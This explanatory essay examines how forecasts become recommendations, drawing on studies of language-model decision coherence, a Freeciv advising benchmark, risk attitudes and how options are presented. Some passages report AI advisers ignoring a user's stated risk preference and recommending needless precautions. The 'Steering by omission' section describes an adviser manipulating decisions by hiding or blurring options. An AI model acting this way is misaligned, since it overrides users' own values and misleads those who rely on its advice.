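The pilot therefore wasn't a good test of whether the recommended programmes would have helped people find work. It does show that advice based on estimated effects instead of risks can still go unused. Liu and colleagues suggest that staff may ignore an algorithm if they disagree with its goals. Caseworkers may also know things about a job seeker that the records leave out, as nurses and judges often do.

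### Forecasts for farmers

Decision makers don't have to choose between risk and effect when nothing they do can change the event. A farmer deciding what to plant before the monsoon, like the commuter with an umbrella, needs only an ordinary forecast of when the rain will come.

Suppose the monsoon comes early in half of all years. Rice earns a farmer 100 if the rain is early and nothing if it is late, while millet earns 60 either way. Without a forecast, rice earns 50 on average, so the farmer plants millet and earns 60. Suppose a public weather service then offers a forecast that is right 80% of the time, whether it predicts early or late rain. When it predicts early rain, rice earns 80 on average, so the farmer plants rice. When it predicts late rain, the farmer plants millet. The farmer's average income rises to 70.

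The weather service can learn from past rainfall without knowing what farmers planted, and it can check every forecast afterwards whatever they planted. Forecasters of pretrial crime or school dropout can't do either, because the decisions courts and schools make can affect the outcomes being forecast.

A forecast that is right less than 60% of the time doesn't help the farmer, because millet remains the better crop whatever the forecast. The farmer also needs to know what each crop will earn, which may depend on what other people do. If the weather service sends the same forecast to millions of farmers and they all plant rice, the price of rice may fall even though the rain comes as predicted.

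## How well do language models turn forecasts into recommendations?

A farmer choosing a crop has to combine a forecast of rain with what each crop would earn. A language model has to do the same when it makes a recommendation, and it can give bad advice even when its forecast is good. It might change the forecast when given the stakes, choose an action that doesn't follow from the forecast, or recommend something without information about the stakes.

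Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested for all three errors. They took 200 cases from 20 public datasets on subjects such as loan defaults, hospital readmissions and machine failures. They first asked a model five times for the probability of an event and averaged the answers. In a fresh conversation, they gave it the same evidence and a decision to make, and asked for a probability and an action. Without changing the evidence, they varied the penalties for the two possible mistakes and the wording of the choice, which might involve buying insurance, placing a bet or taking a fixed fee.

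### One risk, two right answers

In one case, a university can offer a student academic support or do nothing. Suppose the student has a 10% risk of dropping out. The table uses two of the study's five cost ratios, and a correct choice has a cost of zero.

| Cost of unneeded support | Cost of missing a dropout | Expected cost of offering support | Expected cost of doing nothing | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
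| 100 | 1,000 | 0.9 × 100 = 90 | 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 | Offer support |
| 200 | 1,000 | 0.9 × 200 = 180 | 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 | Do nothing |

Offering support is better when the risk is at least

cost of unneeded support / (cost of unneeded support + cost of missing a dropout).

This threshold is 9.1% in the first row and 16.7% in the second, so a 10% risk justifies opposite actions.

Yamin and colleagues tested six small open models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families. Organisations that must keep their data on their own computers often rely on models of this size. When the models had to answer immediately, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. Reasoning step by step cut this rate to 5–8% for three of the larger models, but it was still 15–50% for the others.

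The researchers then fine-tuned each model to repeat its original probability and choose the action that followed from it. The table gives the range across models.

| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that contradict the stated probability (immediate answers) | 25–50% | Lower for every model, but still 16–43% on unfamiliar kinds of wording |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning (three of the larger models) | 5–8% | Under 2% on familiar wordings |
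| Average shift in probability once the stakes appear, beyond random variation (immediate answers) | 16–24 points | 2–12 points |
| Cases where the model correctly says which costs are missing, if any (immediate answers) | 11–43% | 85–99.7% |

The skill of choosing an action carried over well to new subjects. When answering immediately, five models had error rates on five datasets left out of training that were within three percentage points of their rates on familiar datasets, and the sixth model's error rate was lower on the new datasets. The skill carried over less well to new wordings. When reasoning step by step, three fine-tuned models did worse on unfamiliar kinds of wording than they had before training, which suggests that they had partly learned the format of the questions instead of the rule.

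To test whether models notice a missing cost, the researchers replaced one or both costs in half of the cases with an irrelevant sentence of similar length. For example, instead of stating the cost of unneeded support, the text might say that the support takes about 45 minutes. Before fine-tuning, the models did worse than the 50% they would have scored by always answering "nothing is missing". Fine-tuning largely fixed this, but the same models then chose the wrong action in 12–27% of the cases that stated both costs. The best system used one model to check for missing costs and another to make the decision, and it was right in 88–99% of all cases for five of the six models.

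These results measure whether a model's decisions fit its forecasts, not whether the forecasts are accurate. The training never used the true outcomes, so a fine-tuned model can consistently act on a bad forecast. The costs also assume that support would prevent the loss from a dropout, so the models didn't have to estimate how much support would help. The results may not apply to the most capable models, which Yamin and colleagues describe as imperfect but fairly coherent decision makers.

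### Advisers in a strategy game

Recommending is harder when nobody has listed the possible actions or their costs. *CIVWORLDBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilisations expand, trade and fight. The researchers can save a game, change one thing and play it again, so they can check forecasts of what different actions would lead to.

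Eleven language models forecast the course of the game, inferred hidden facts such as how aggressive a rival was, and predicted the effects of changes. Models that were good at ordinary forecasting were not always good at the other tasks. GLM-5.3 forecast quantities best but was no better than chance at ranking rivals by their hidden traits. In the main setting, all eleven models would have predicted the size of effects more accurately by always predicting no effect. They shifted their forecasts too much, and about as much for trivial changes as for important ones.

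The researchers then tested four of the models as advisers. In each of 36 games, an agent running on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next wrote a plan and revised it, either alone or after advice. The researchers played each plan four times for 20 turns. The first three scores below measure how far each model got from a simple baseline toward an estimated ceiling. The last column compares the advised plan with the one the agent revised alone.

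| Adviser | Forecasting | Hidden facts | Effects of changes | Gain in game score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 36.6% | 2.8% | 26.7% | −0.66 (−2.70 to 1.33) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33.5% | 19.7% | 37.7% | 1.28 (−0.47 to 3.11) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.7% | 26.0% | 19.0% | 1.40 (−0.26 to 3.00) |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 24.1% | 12.3% | 19.7% | 0.19 (−1.38 to 1.69) |

The best forecaster of the four was the least helpful adviser, but the intervals for how much each adviser helped all include zero. The clearest difference between advisers is between Opus and Kimi, at 1.94 points (0.55 to 3.54), though the researchers did not adjust it for the number of comparisons. Li and colleagues suggest that good advice depends more on understanding rivals and the effects of actions than on ordinary forecasting. Four advisers are too few to establish this, and Sol helped more than Kimi despite scoring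 lower on understanding the effects of actions.

In two of the games, the quality of the forecast did not match the quality of the advice. In one, the agent planned to abandon two undefended cities because a calculator gave them a 100% chance of falling. Opus pointed out that this was the chance of losing a city if a rival attacked it, not the chance of an attack. It also recommended buying a defender for a third city. The revised plan scored 22 points more on average and saved two more cities. But Opus's forecast for the original plan was much too high. It gave an 80% chance of a score between 132 and 174, while the actual scores were between 83 and 111.

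In the other game, Sol forecast only a 7% chance that the agent would lose any of its eight cities, and none fell. Sol still recommended higher taxes and stronger defences as a precaution. The agent raised taxes even sooner than Sol had suggested, its research slowed, and it scored 8 points less than with its original plan. Li and colleagues chose both games after seeing the results, so these examples don't show how often such cases occur.

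The advisers were better at suggesting plans than at judging them. When the researchers used trial runs to pick the best plan for each game, adding the advisers' plans to the candidates raised the score by 2.36 points (0.80 to 4.19). Picking plans by the advisers' forecasts produced no clear gain. In a longer test of 76 games, the agent's average final score was 157.5 without advice, 164.0 with advice from Flash-Next and 160.8 with advice from Kimi, but both gains could be due to chance.

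Freeciv also makes advising easier in one respect, because the game's score defines a good result. The study used a single game engine, computer-controlled rivals and one agent to carry out the advice. It is good evidence that forecasting and advising can be tested separately, but weak evidence about which models would advise people best.

### More accurate, less profitable

Prediction markets can be used to measure the value of a forecast in money. In Prophet Arena, a test of language-model forecasters, Yang and colleagues simulated bets on 1,367 real events from the market Kalshi. For each yes/no question, they bet $1 on whichever side was underpriced according to the model's forecast. The table shows four of the 24 entries. The full set includes the market's own prices and several models at more than one setting.

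| Model | Brier score (rank) | Average amount returned per $1 (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.184 (1st) | $0.94 (6th) |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 (6th) | $0.86 (21st) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.193 (10th) | $0.98 (1st) |
| GPT-4o | 0.198 (16th) | $0.97 (2nd) |

All 24 entries lost money on average. The returns are noisy, with a 95% interval of about $0.89 to $1.08 for Opus 4.1, so the exact ranking means little. But a more accurate forecast can earn less even without noise. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, and a market sells "yes" and "no" contracts for 50 cents each, paying $1 if correct. A 45% forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.26, compared with 0.33 for a 90% forecast (lower is better). But the 45% forecast leads to a bet on "no", which loses 10 cents on average, while the 90% forecast leads to a bet on "yes", which gains 10 cents.

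A forecast's value also depends on what the decision maker already knows. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) reports that the best of four language models had a Brier score 25% worse than existing forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical models. Yet combining the four models' forecasts with the existing ones improved the score by 3.4%. To see how less accurate forecasts can help, suppose a market gives 60% to each of two events whose true chances are 70% and 50%, while a model gives them 90% and 30%. The model's errors are twice as large as the market's, but moving the market's forecasts a third of the way towards the model's makes both exactly right.

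Which forecast is most valuable can also depend on how the decision maker feels about risk. Yang and colleagues compare two forecasters of an event that happens half the time, again with contracts at 50 cents. One always says 0% or 100% and is wrong in, say, 2% of cases. The other says 67% three quarters of the time and 0% otherwise, and is perfectly calibrated. Their Brier scores are 0.02 and 0.17. Someone who cares only about average winnings should follow the more accurate forecaster and stake everything each time, but will lose everything in 2% of cases. Someone who follows the calibrated forecaster can put two thirds of the money on "yes" and one third on "no" when the forecast is 67%, and never loses everything. Yang and colleagues assume that losing everything is infinitely bad for the bettor, which makes the less accurate forecaster the better one to follow.

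### Whose attitude to risk should a model apply?

An adviser that only states probabilities can leave the attitude to risk to the user, but one that recommends an action has to apply some attitude. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) give the example of Nate and Kate, who are each choosing between two restaurants. A popular new place takes no reservations, and each has a 50% chance of getting a table. A mediocre one is certain to have room. Both value dinner at the new place more than twice as much as dinner at the mediocre one. If the dinners are worth 100 and 40, and failing to get a table is worth 0, trying the new place has an expected utility of 50 and is the standard recommendation. Nate tries it, but Kate prefers the certain dinner.

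Utilities for the outcomes alone cannot explain some common choices, which is a problem for the reply that Kate must value certainty and so has different utilities from Nate. Most people prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Let u(x) be the utility of $x million, with u(0) = 0. The first preference means that u(1) > 0.89u(1) + 0.10u(5), so 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5). The second means that 0.10u(5) > 0.11u(1), which contradicts the first.

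A model that maximises expected utility will sometimes recommend an option the user would reject, even if it knows the user's utilities for every outcome. Some theorists consider maximising expected utility the only rational rule, and on that view the model may be correcting the user's mistake. Clatterbuck and colleagues instead stress that most people are at least somewhat averse to risk, and that users could lose trust in a system that doesn't match their attitude to risk.

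They describe two ways to set the attitude to risk of AI agents, which are systems that act with little supervision. A proxy agent copies its user's attitude, as a personal assistant follows a client's wishes. The developers of an off-the-shelf tool set or tightly limit its attitude, as professional rules limit what a lawyer may do for a client. The same choice arises for a model that only makes recommendations.

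Copying the user's attitude to risk makes sense for a choice of restaurant, because the user bears the result. It is harder to defend when a reckless choice would hurt other people, and it could expose the developer to legal claims. It also requires measuring the user's attitude, and Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that some ways of doing this are much more reliable than others. They warn that hypothetical choices don't predict real ones.

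### Training that makes models cautious

Models also differ in their willingness to take risks. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) gave 50 language models five tests of this, repeating each question 100 times. One question gave the model $10 and asked how much it would invest in an asset with a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the stake. Each dollar invested gains about 15 cents on average, so someone indifferent to risk would invest all $10. Some models always did, while others invested little or nothing. A model's willingness to take risks was fairly stable when the researchers multiplied the stakes by 10 or 100.

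The researchers then fine-tuned five models on up to 178 examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers, a simple form of alignment training. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2–8%. In an earlier version of the paper, *AI as Decision-Maker* (2024), the fine-tuned model invested more cautiously than the original model, especially in recessions.

The models stayed cautious even when the researchers told them to welcome risk. If deployed advisers behave the same way, describing a user's attitude to risk in the prompt may not be enough to make a model follow it. The training also affected forecasts of investment based on company earnings calls. Light or moderate alignment sometimes improved accuracy, but too much made the forecasts too low.

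The experiment supports a causal link in these five models, but they are now old, and developers' own alignment training is far more extensive than 178 examples. The tests also measured how much the model itself would invest, which may differ from what it would advise a user to invest. Still, the result suggests that an adviser that keeps recommending savings accounts may have learned caution from alignment training rather than from a reward for accurate forecasts.

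## How should an advisory model present the options?

A model that recommends a single option has to apply some attitude to risk, which may not be the user's. Other formats leave more of the decision to the user. The table compares four of them for a patient with a painful knee.

| Format | Example | What the patient still has to do | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recommendation | "Have the operation" | Accept or refuse | The adviser applies its own values |
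| Shortlist | "Consider the operation or physiotherapy" | Choose between a few options | A good option may be missing |
| Forecast for every option | The chance of less pain with each treatment | Weigh up all the outcomes | The patient may misread or ignore the forecasts |
| Attention signal | "This decision matters, so take your time" | Everything else | It doesn't help someone who has no idea what to do |

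Most studies test only one or two of these formats, so they don't give an overall ranking.

### When the best move is bad advice

Chess is a good setting for comparing formats, because a chess engine evaluates moves far better than any person. In *Action vs. attention signals for human-AI collaboration* (2025), Poulidis, Ge and colleagues studied about 300 players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles. In some games, an AI tool showed players the best move at critical moments. In others, it flagged such moments without suggesting a move. In the rest, players had no help.

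Showing players the best move improved that move more than an attention signal did, but the players then made more mistakes and took longer to decide on the moves that followed. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* quotes one player who "got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating." Attention signals improved both the flagged move and the later ones.

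Players did better with either attention signals or recommended moves than with no help. For expert players, attention signals gave over 70% of the benefit of showing the move. Less experienced players gained less from the signals, probably because knowing that a move matters doesn't help much if they can't find a good one.

Poulidis and colleagues think players did worse afterwards because the recommendations had interrupted their thinking and reduced their effort. The engine's move may also have led to positions that were too hard for them. An engine picks the move that is best if perfect play follows, but a person has to play the rest of the game. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, instead choose the move with the highest value of

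reward now + expected result if this player continues from the next position.

Suppose move A would win 90% of the time if the engine played on, but only 50% of the time if this player did. For move B, the figures are 75% and 60%. The engine recommends A, but the player will do better with B. (These numbers are invented.)

A model trained on 256 million positions from online games, with players of widely varying strength, estimated how real players would continue. In 600 games with a small sample of 20 players, its advice significantly improved the results of weak and average players and did about as well as the engine's advice for strong ones. The reasoning also applies outside chess. A drug that works best when patients never miss a dose may be the wrong one for somebody who often forgets. A forecast for an option should therefore describe what will happen if this person chooses it, including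 their likely mistakes.

### Showing people the forecasts

Giving people a forecast and leaving the decision to them avoids some of these problems, but people don't always use forecasts well. In an experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), people who checked facts with the help of AI predictions gave the predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. They also made less effort when the AI's confidence was high.

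For checking factual claims, the best arrangement was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and leave the rest to people, who also saw its predictions. Almost all the benefit came from the automated cases. Whether a claim is true doesn't depend on what the checker wants, so this result is weak evidence about decisions that depend on a person's values, such as whether to have an operation.

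### Narrowing the choice to an action set

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tests a shortlist called an action set. The system offers people a limited number of actions, and they can choose only from these.

An AI agent scores every available action by how well things are likely to go after it. The system rescales the scores so that the best action gets 1 and the worst gets 0, then keeps every action that scores within a fixed distance, ε, of the best. People can choose any action when ε is 1, but usually only the top-scoring one when ε is 0.

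Suppose the AI scores four actions at −10, −11, −14 and −20. The rescaled scores are 1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0, so with ε at 0.12 the set contains the first two. The set is larger when more actions score close to the best one, so people get a choice mainly when the AI rates the top actions as almost equally good.

The developers have to find the value of ε that works best for real users. Straitouri and colleagues use a bandit algorithm, which learns which choice gives the best results by trying several. It splits the range from 0 to 1 in half and has people perform the task with ε at the midpoint of each half. It drops any interval whose average result is far below the best, then splits the remaining intervals in half and tests those halves more thoroughly. This works only if a small change in ε has a small effect on the average result. To ensure this, the system adds a small random amount to the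 score of every action except the best.

The researchers tested the system on 1,600 people, who each played ten rounds of a game about fighting a wildfire in a forest drawn as a grid of 100 tiles. At each step, the player put out the fire on one burning tile, and the other fires could spread. The system faded out the burning tiles that players were not allowed to choose.

With ε at its best setting, around 0.1, players with action sets earned a reward 29.65% higher than unaided players, who could choose any burning tile. The reward was the negative of the number of tiles that caught fire, with later ones counting slightly less, so players with action sets lost roughly 30% fewer tiles. The AI alone also did much better than unaided players, but players with action sets beat it by 2.31%.

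Most of the improvement therefore came from stopping people from making choices that the AI considered bad. But the small lead over the AI suggests that people also added something of their own. The lead may be slightly exaggerated, because the researchers picked the best setting using the same games they used to measure it.

In theory, a well-tuned system should never do worse on average than the person or the AI alone, because the range of ε includes both of these cases. But this holds only for the task and the people used in the tuning. The researchers acknowledge that they tested the system on only one toy game, and they used the same ε in every situation. Players also had to choose from the set the system offered. A doctor who knew of a good treatment outside the set would probably ignore the set, and a system that could prevent this would sometimes do harm.

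### Why a set of likely answers may not help

A prediction set lists possible answers, such as the diagnoses a patient might have, instead of actions. Straitouri and colleagues point to earlier systems in which experts who had to choose from such a set were more accurate than either experts or the model working alone. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues against assuming that prediction sets help in general.

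Conformal prediction is a popular way of building sets of options that contain the right answer a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. Suppose a developer has 99 past patients with known diagnoses. For each patient, the developer subtracts the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis from 1, so worse predictions get higher scores. The developer then sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest. If that is 0.8, the set for a new patient includes every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 20%. If the new patient comes from the same population as the others, the set has at least a 90% chance of containing the true diagnosis.

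Hullman and colleagues use the example of a docter who examines photographs of skin conditions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives a patient a 55% chance of psoriasis, 25% of eczema, 15% of melanoma and 5% of something else. The model's prediction set contains psoriasis and eczema but leaves out melanoma, although a 15% chance of a deadly cancer is a good reason to see a specialist. The method treats all missed diagnoses alike, however serious.

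The set also doesn't show which of its members are more likely, so the doctor needs another way to choose between them. With calibrated probabilities, the doctor could calculate the expected utility of each action. Hullman and colleagues cite a result that prediction sets are ideal for people who want the best possible worst case, but many people have other goals.

The 90% is also an average over all patients, and doctors can easily mistake it for the chance that the set is right for the patient in front of them. If half of the patients are easy to diagnose and their sets are right 99% of the time, sets for the other half could be right only 81% of the time.

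The main argument for prediction sets is practical. A model's stated probabilities are often badly calibrated, and correcting them across many possible diagnoses can take more data than anyone has. A set can also remind a hurried doctor of a condition they might overlook. These are good reasons to test prediction sets, but a 90% guarantee doesn't show that people will make better decisions with them. This objection doesn't apply to the wildfire study, which tuned the sets by how well people did with them.

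### How many options?

The best length for a shortlist depends on how much the adviser knows about what the person wants. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria, 2026) models a shopper who describes a product to an AI assistant and then chooses from its suggestions. Describing the product more precisely takes more effort, and so does searching a longer list. In the model, search effort grows with the logarithm of the list's length, so going from 10 options to 20 adds as much effort as going from one to two.

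If the assistant draws its suggestions at random from its beliefs about the shopper's ideal product, it is often best for the shopper to give a partial description and the assistant to respond with several suggestions. The suggestions have to cover the features the shopper didn't mention. If each feature has three possible levels, such as a low, medium or high price, two unmentioned features give nine combinations and three give 27.

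Dong and colleagues calculate that a list of 15 options is best for products with 15 relevant features, under plausible assumptions about the effort involved. That number is a rough guide, because the growth rate they report, 0.15 per feature, implies only nine or ten options. If the assistant can instead shift its suggestions towards the shopper's description by the ideal amount, the best approach uses either a precise description or a long list, whichever takes less effort, but not both.

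This is a theoretical result, and it assumes that shoppers can recognise the best product when they see it and that the assistant's objective matches theirs. Patients can't tell from a list which treatment will work, so they gain less from extra options and more from good forecasts.

### Steering by omission

An adviser that writes the list of options can influence the decision without making a false forecast. Suppose one treatment cures 70% of patients and another cures 5%. An experienced doctor would not believe a forecast false enough to make the second look better. But the adviser could steer the doctor to the second by leaving the first off the list, and checking its forecasts against the results would not reveal the omission.

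Under one proposed reward, the adviser gets a share of the result, so it earns less if it hides the best option. Under another, advisers are scored against each other and gain nothing by either hiding or mentioning that option, so the decision maker needs to write the list of options or get it from someone else.

An adviser can also steer a decision when an option is loosely defined. In Hudson's example, a professor lists restaurants but not dishes, so the adviser can lead them to order something cheap by predicting that they won't enjoy the meal.

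Suppose the professor orders the soup if the adviser forecasts a 10% chance of enjoying the meal, and the special if it forecasts 80%. The professor has a 10% chance of enjoying the soup and an 80% chance of enjoying the special, so both forecasts are honest, because each is correct once the professor has reacted to it. But the expected Brier loss is 0.09 for the first forecast and 0.16 for the second, so rewarding the adviser for accuracy favors the forecast that leads to the soup. If the professor lists the soup and the special as separate options, the adviser can no longer steer the professor to the soup in this way.

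Hudson suggests keeping such a detailed list manageable by asking in stages, first about the cuisine, then the restaurant and finally the dish. Another method is to ask an adviser which option the decision maker will choose, then compare that option with all the others as a group.

Omitting options or defining them loosely can mislead patients even when no one means to steer them. A hospital's model may cover only the treatments the hospital offers, and "physiotherapy" could mean two sessions or twenty.

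### The effect of a near-copy

Dividing options finely can also change a model's choice, because some of the resulting options may be almost the same. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a blue bus, and the bus company adds a red bus that is otherwise identical. The commuter should still drive half the time and split the other half between the buses. A model that keeps the odds between driving and the blue bus the same will instead give each of the three options a one-third chance, which lowers its estimate of how likely the commuter is to drive from one-half to one-third.

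Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested how the list of options affects Jev, a commercial model that gives a probability for each option. The tasks were to sort short texts, such as customers' messages to a bank, into categories. They first gave the model two options, the right category and its strongest alternative, then added a third and measured how the odds between the first two changed. They had fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

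Every kind of added option changed the odds more than repeating an identical request did. A reworded copy of the wrong answer had the largest effect. For the banking messages, adding the copy changed the model's top choice in 15% of cases, compared with 5–6% for other additions. When the model had been unsure, the copy changed the top choice in 31% of cases and other additions changed it in 14–16%. Some of these changes were random, since the model sometimes answers the same question differently.

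The copy's probability came mostly from the option it resembled. In the unsure cases, the average probability of the right answer fell only from 65.6% to 64.0%. The original wrong answer fell from about 34% to 24%, and its copy got 12%. The same kind of split could change a recommendation. Suppose a model gives surgery 55% and physiotherapy 45%. If somebody lists surgery under two names and the model gives them 30% and 25%, physiotherapy ranks first.

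Adding one option hardly changed Jev's overall accuracy, because it helped in some cases and hurt in others. But adding unrelated categories until there were 255 options lowered accuracy from 85.3% to 81.4%.

Asking a separate yes/no question about each option made the scores almost independent of the list, but the model then picked the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often. Comparing options therefore seems to help the model, even though it makes the scores depend on the list. A small open language model that received all the options in its prompt was even more sensitive to added options than Jev. The study tested classification, not advice, but a model that recommends treatments from a list could have the same weakness.

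Action sets can be sensitive to which actions are listed, for a different reason. Suppose we add a hopeless fifth action, with a score of −60, to the earlier example. The original four scores are now rescaled to 1, 0.98, 0.92 and 0.8, so the third action enters the set even though it is no better than before.

### What patient decision aids show

The largest body of evidence on presenting options comes from studies of patient decision aids, which are leaflets, videos or websites for people facing a medical decision. At a minimum, an aid states the decision, describes the options with their benefits and harms, and helps patients work out what matters most to them. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions* explains that the options can include making no change, and that the aids add to a conversation with a clinician instead of replacing it.

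*Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants and 71 different decisions. The trials compared decision aids with usual care, which might include general information or no information.

| Outcome | Effect of the aid (95% interval) | Certainty of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, out of 100 | 11.9 points higher (10.6 to 13.2) | High |
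| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as likely (1.61 to 2.34) | High |
| Choice that matches the patient's informed values | 1.75 times as likely (1.44 to 2.13) | Moderate |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as likely (0.59 to 0.88) | High |
| Regret about the decision, out of 100 | No clear difference (3.1 points lower to 0.6 higher) | High |

Using an aid during a consultation made it about a minute and a half longer, but using one beforehand made no clear difference.

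The result on values matters most for advice, because an option can be right for one patient and wrong for another. It is less certain than the result on knowledge, because only 21 trials measured it, while 107 measured knowledge. Cochrane's *Do decision aids help people make decisions about healthcare* also reports that no trial measured whether patients got the health outcomes they preferred, and that there is too little evidence on whether they kept to their choice.

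These results show that ordinary patients can use a list of options with forecasts, which is encouraging for AI advisers. But developers can check the contents of a decision aid before any patient sees it, whereas a language model writes a new list for each user, so a missing option or a wrong number may go unnoticed.

### What a good list should state

A person first needs to know the chance of each important outcome, including harms, under each option. These probabilities go into expected utility. A single score for each option is not enough, because it hides the adviser's judgement of how much each outcome matters. The options must also be specific enough that the person knows what they would be choosing.

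An advisory model should include doing nothing among the options, because the value of an action depends on what would happen without it. If 80% of patients recover after taking a drug and 78% recover without it, the drug helps only two patients in every hundred, and its side effects may outweigh that benefit. A patient who saw only the 80% figure could think the drug was well worth taking.

The list should also include the uncertainty in each forecast, at least when the person could wait or learn more. Suppose an old drug works for 65% of patients, and a new one works for either 90% or 30%, with both equally likely. The new drug's overall chance of working is 60%, so someone who has to decide now should take the old one. But if a study will soon show which rate is right, someone who waits can take the new drug if the rate is 90% and the old one if it is 30%. Their average chance is then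 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 65% = 77.5%. They couldn't see this reason to wait from a list that gave only the 65% and the 60%.

Seeing the evidence behind a forecast helps users judge whether the forecast answers the right question. With the pneumonia model, a note that patients with asthma had usually received intensive care would have warned a doctor not to send them home.

The adviser should also name the main options it left out and explain why. Leaving out an option harms nobody if another option is better on every outcome. But if the adviser leaves out an option because it is expensive or risky, it makes a value judgement that the person might reject. An adviser can't name every possible action, but it can state the rule it used to select options, such as "only treatments available at this hospital". A dishonest adviser can still steer the person by not disclosing that it left an option out.

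| Item | Support |
|---|---|
| Expected benefits and harms of each option | Tested in trials of decision aids, but only together with the rest of the aid |
| Result of doing nothing | Included in some tested aids; its separate effect is unknown |
| Help in working out what matters to the person | Tested in the same trials, again only as part of the whole aid |
| Uncertainty of each forecast | Argument |
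| Evidence behind each forecast | Argument and expert opinion |
| Options left out, and why | Argument |
| Options defined in enough detail | Argument, from Hudson's model |
| No near-copies of the same option | Tested on models that sort text, but not on advice to people |

Experts don't fully agree with this list. The latest version of IPDAS, the international standards for patient decision aids, now requires an aid to use the best available evidence. But it lists stating the uncertainty about the probabilities as a feature that improves an aid, no longer as an essential one. The experts made these decisions by consensus, without testing each item separately. Researchers could test the items by removing them one at a time from an aid that already works.

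## What should be measured before an adviser is trusted?

A hospital or public body considering an AI adviser can measure the adviser's forecasts, the decisions they would lead to, or the results for the people affected. The measures below are ordered from least to most informative about decisions.

| Measure | What it measures | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| AUC and calibration | How well forecasts match outcomes | Better forecasts lead to better decisions |
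| Net benefit | Whether acting on the forecasts finds enough real cases to justify the false alarms | The action is worth about the same to everyone who really is a case |
| Policy value | The average result if everyone followed the advice | The records include enough people who received each recommended action |
| Randomised trial | The average result when people have access to the adviser | Later users and versions resemble those in the trial |

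Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, reviewed 32 measures for models that forecast yes/no outcomes. They consider the AUC and calibration essential, but say that good results on both cannot justify using a model. They add that no AUC is high enough to make a model useful. (A rising AUC can be a sign that doctors are withholding a treatment from those it helps most.) They recommend also reporting a measure of clinical usefulness, such as net benefit.

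### Net benefit

Net benefit depends on a threshold, the lowest risk at which someone would act. Suppose a blood test suggests that a man may have prostate cancer, and his doctor would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer. The doctor's threshold is then 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, so missing a cancer is nine times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy. For n people and a threshold t,

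net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t/(1 − t).

Here a true positive is a biopsy that finds a dangerous cancer, and a false positive is one that doesn't. In the invented example below, 100 of 1,000 men have a dangerous cancer. Model A puts 200 men above the biopsy threshold and predicts that their risk is 8%, but 35% of them have a dangerous cancer. Model B puts 300 men above the threshold and correctly predicts that their risk is 20%.

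| Strategy at a 10% threshold | AUC | Cancers found | Unnecessary biopsies | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy nobody | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Biopsy everyone | – | 100 | 900 | 0 |
| Follow Model A | 0.78 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow Model B | 0.67 | 60 | 240 | 0.033 |

Model B's net benefit is 0.06 − 0.24 × 1/9 = 0.033, which is as good as finding 33 cancers per 1,000 men with no unnecessary biopsies. Model A ranks the men better, but its net benefit is zero because nobody's predicted probability reaches the threshold. Correcting its probabilities would leave its AUC at 0.78 and raise its net benefit to 0.056.

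*Decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues, 2023) describes a real comparison of two models for prostate biopsies. One had an AUC of 0.67 but was somewhat miscalibrated, and the other had an AUC of 0.61. Neither had a higher net benefit than biopsying every man with a raised blood test result, unless the risk threshold for biopsy was above 30%. Few men would accept a risk that high without having a biopsy.

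Thresholds vary between patients and doctors, so researchers usually plot net benefit over a range of thresholds, in a plot called a decision curve. Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians from several countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40% for surgery on ovarian tumours. If a model has the highest net benefit over the whole range, a hospital can adopt it without choosing one threshold.

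Vickers and colleagues argue against requiring a statistically significant improvement. In their hypothetical study of 600 men, a model would spare nine men in every hundred a biopsy at a 10% threshold, but the result narrowly misses significance. They would use the model anyway, because doctors have to make a choice and the model is the better option on the best estimate. This is a good argument when a model is cheap and easy to abandon, but a hospital that has to buy software and retrain its staff has reason to wait for stronger evidence.

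### The treatment effect behind the threshold

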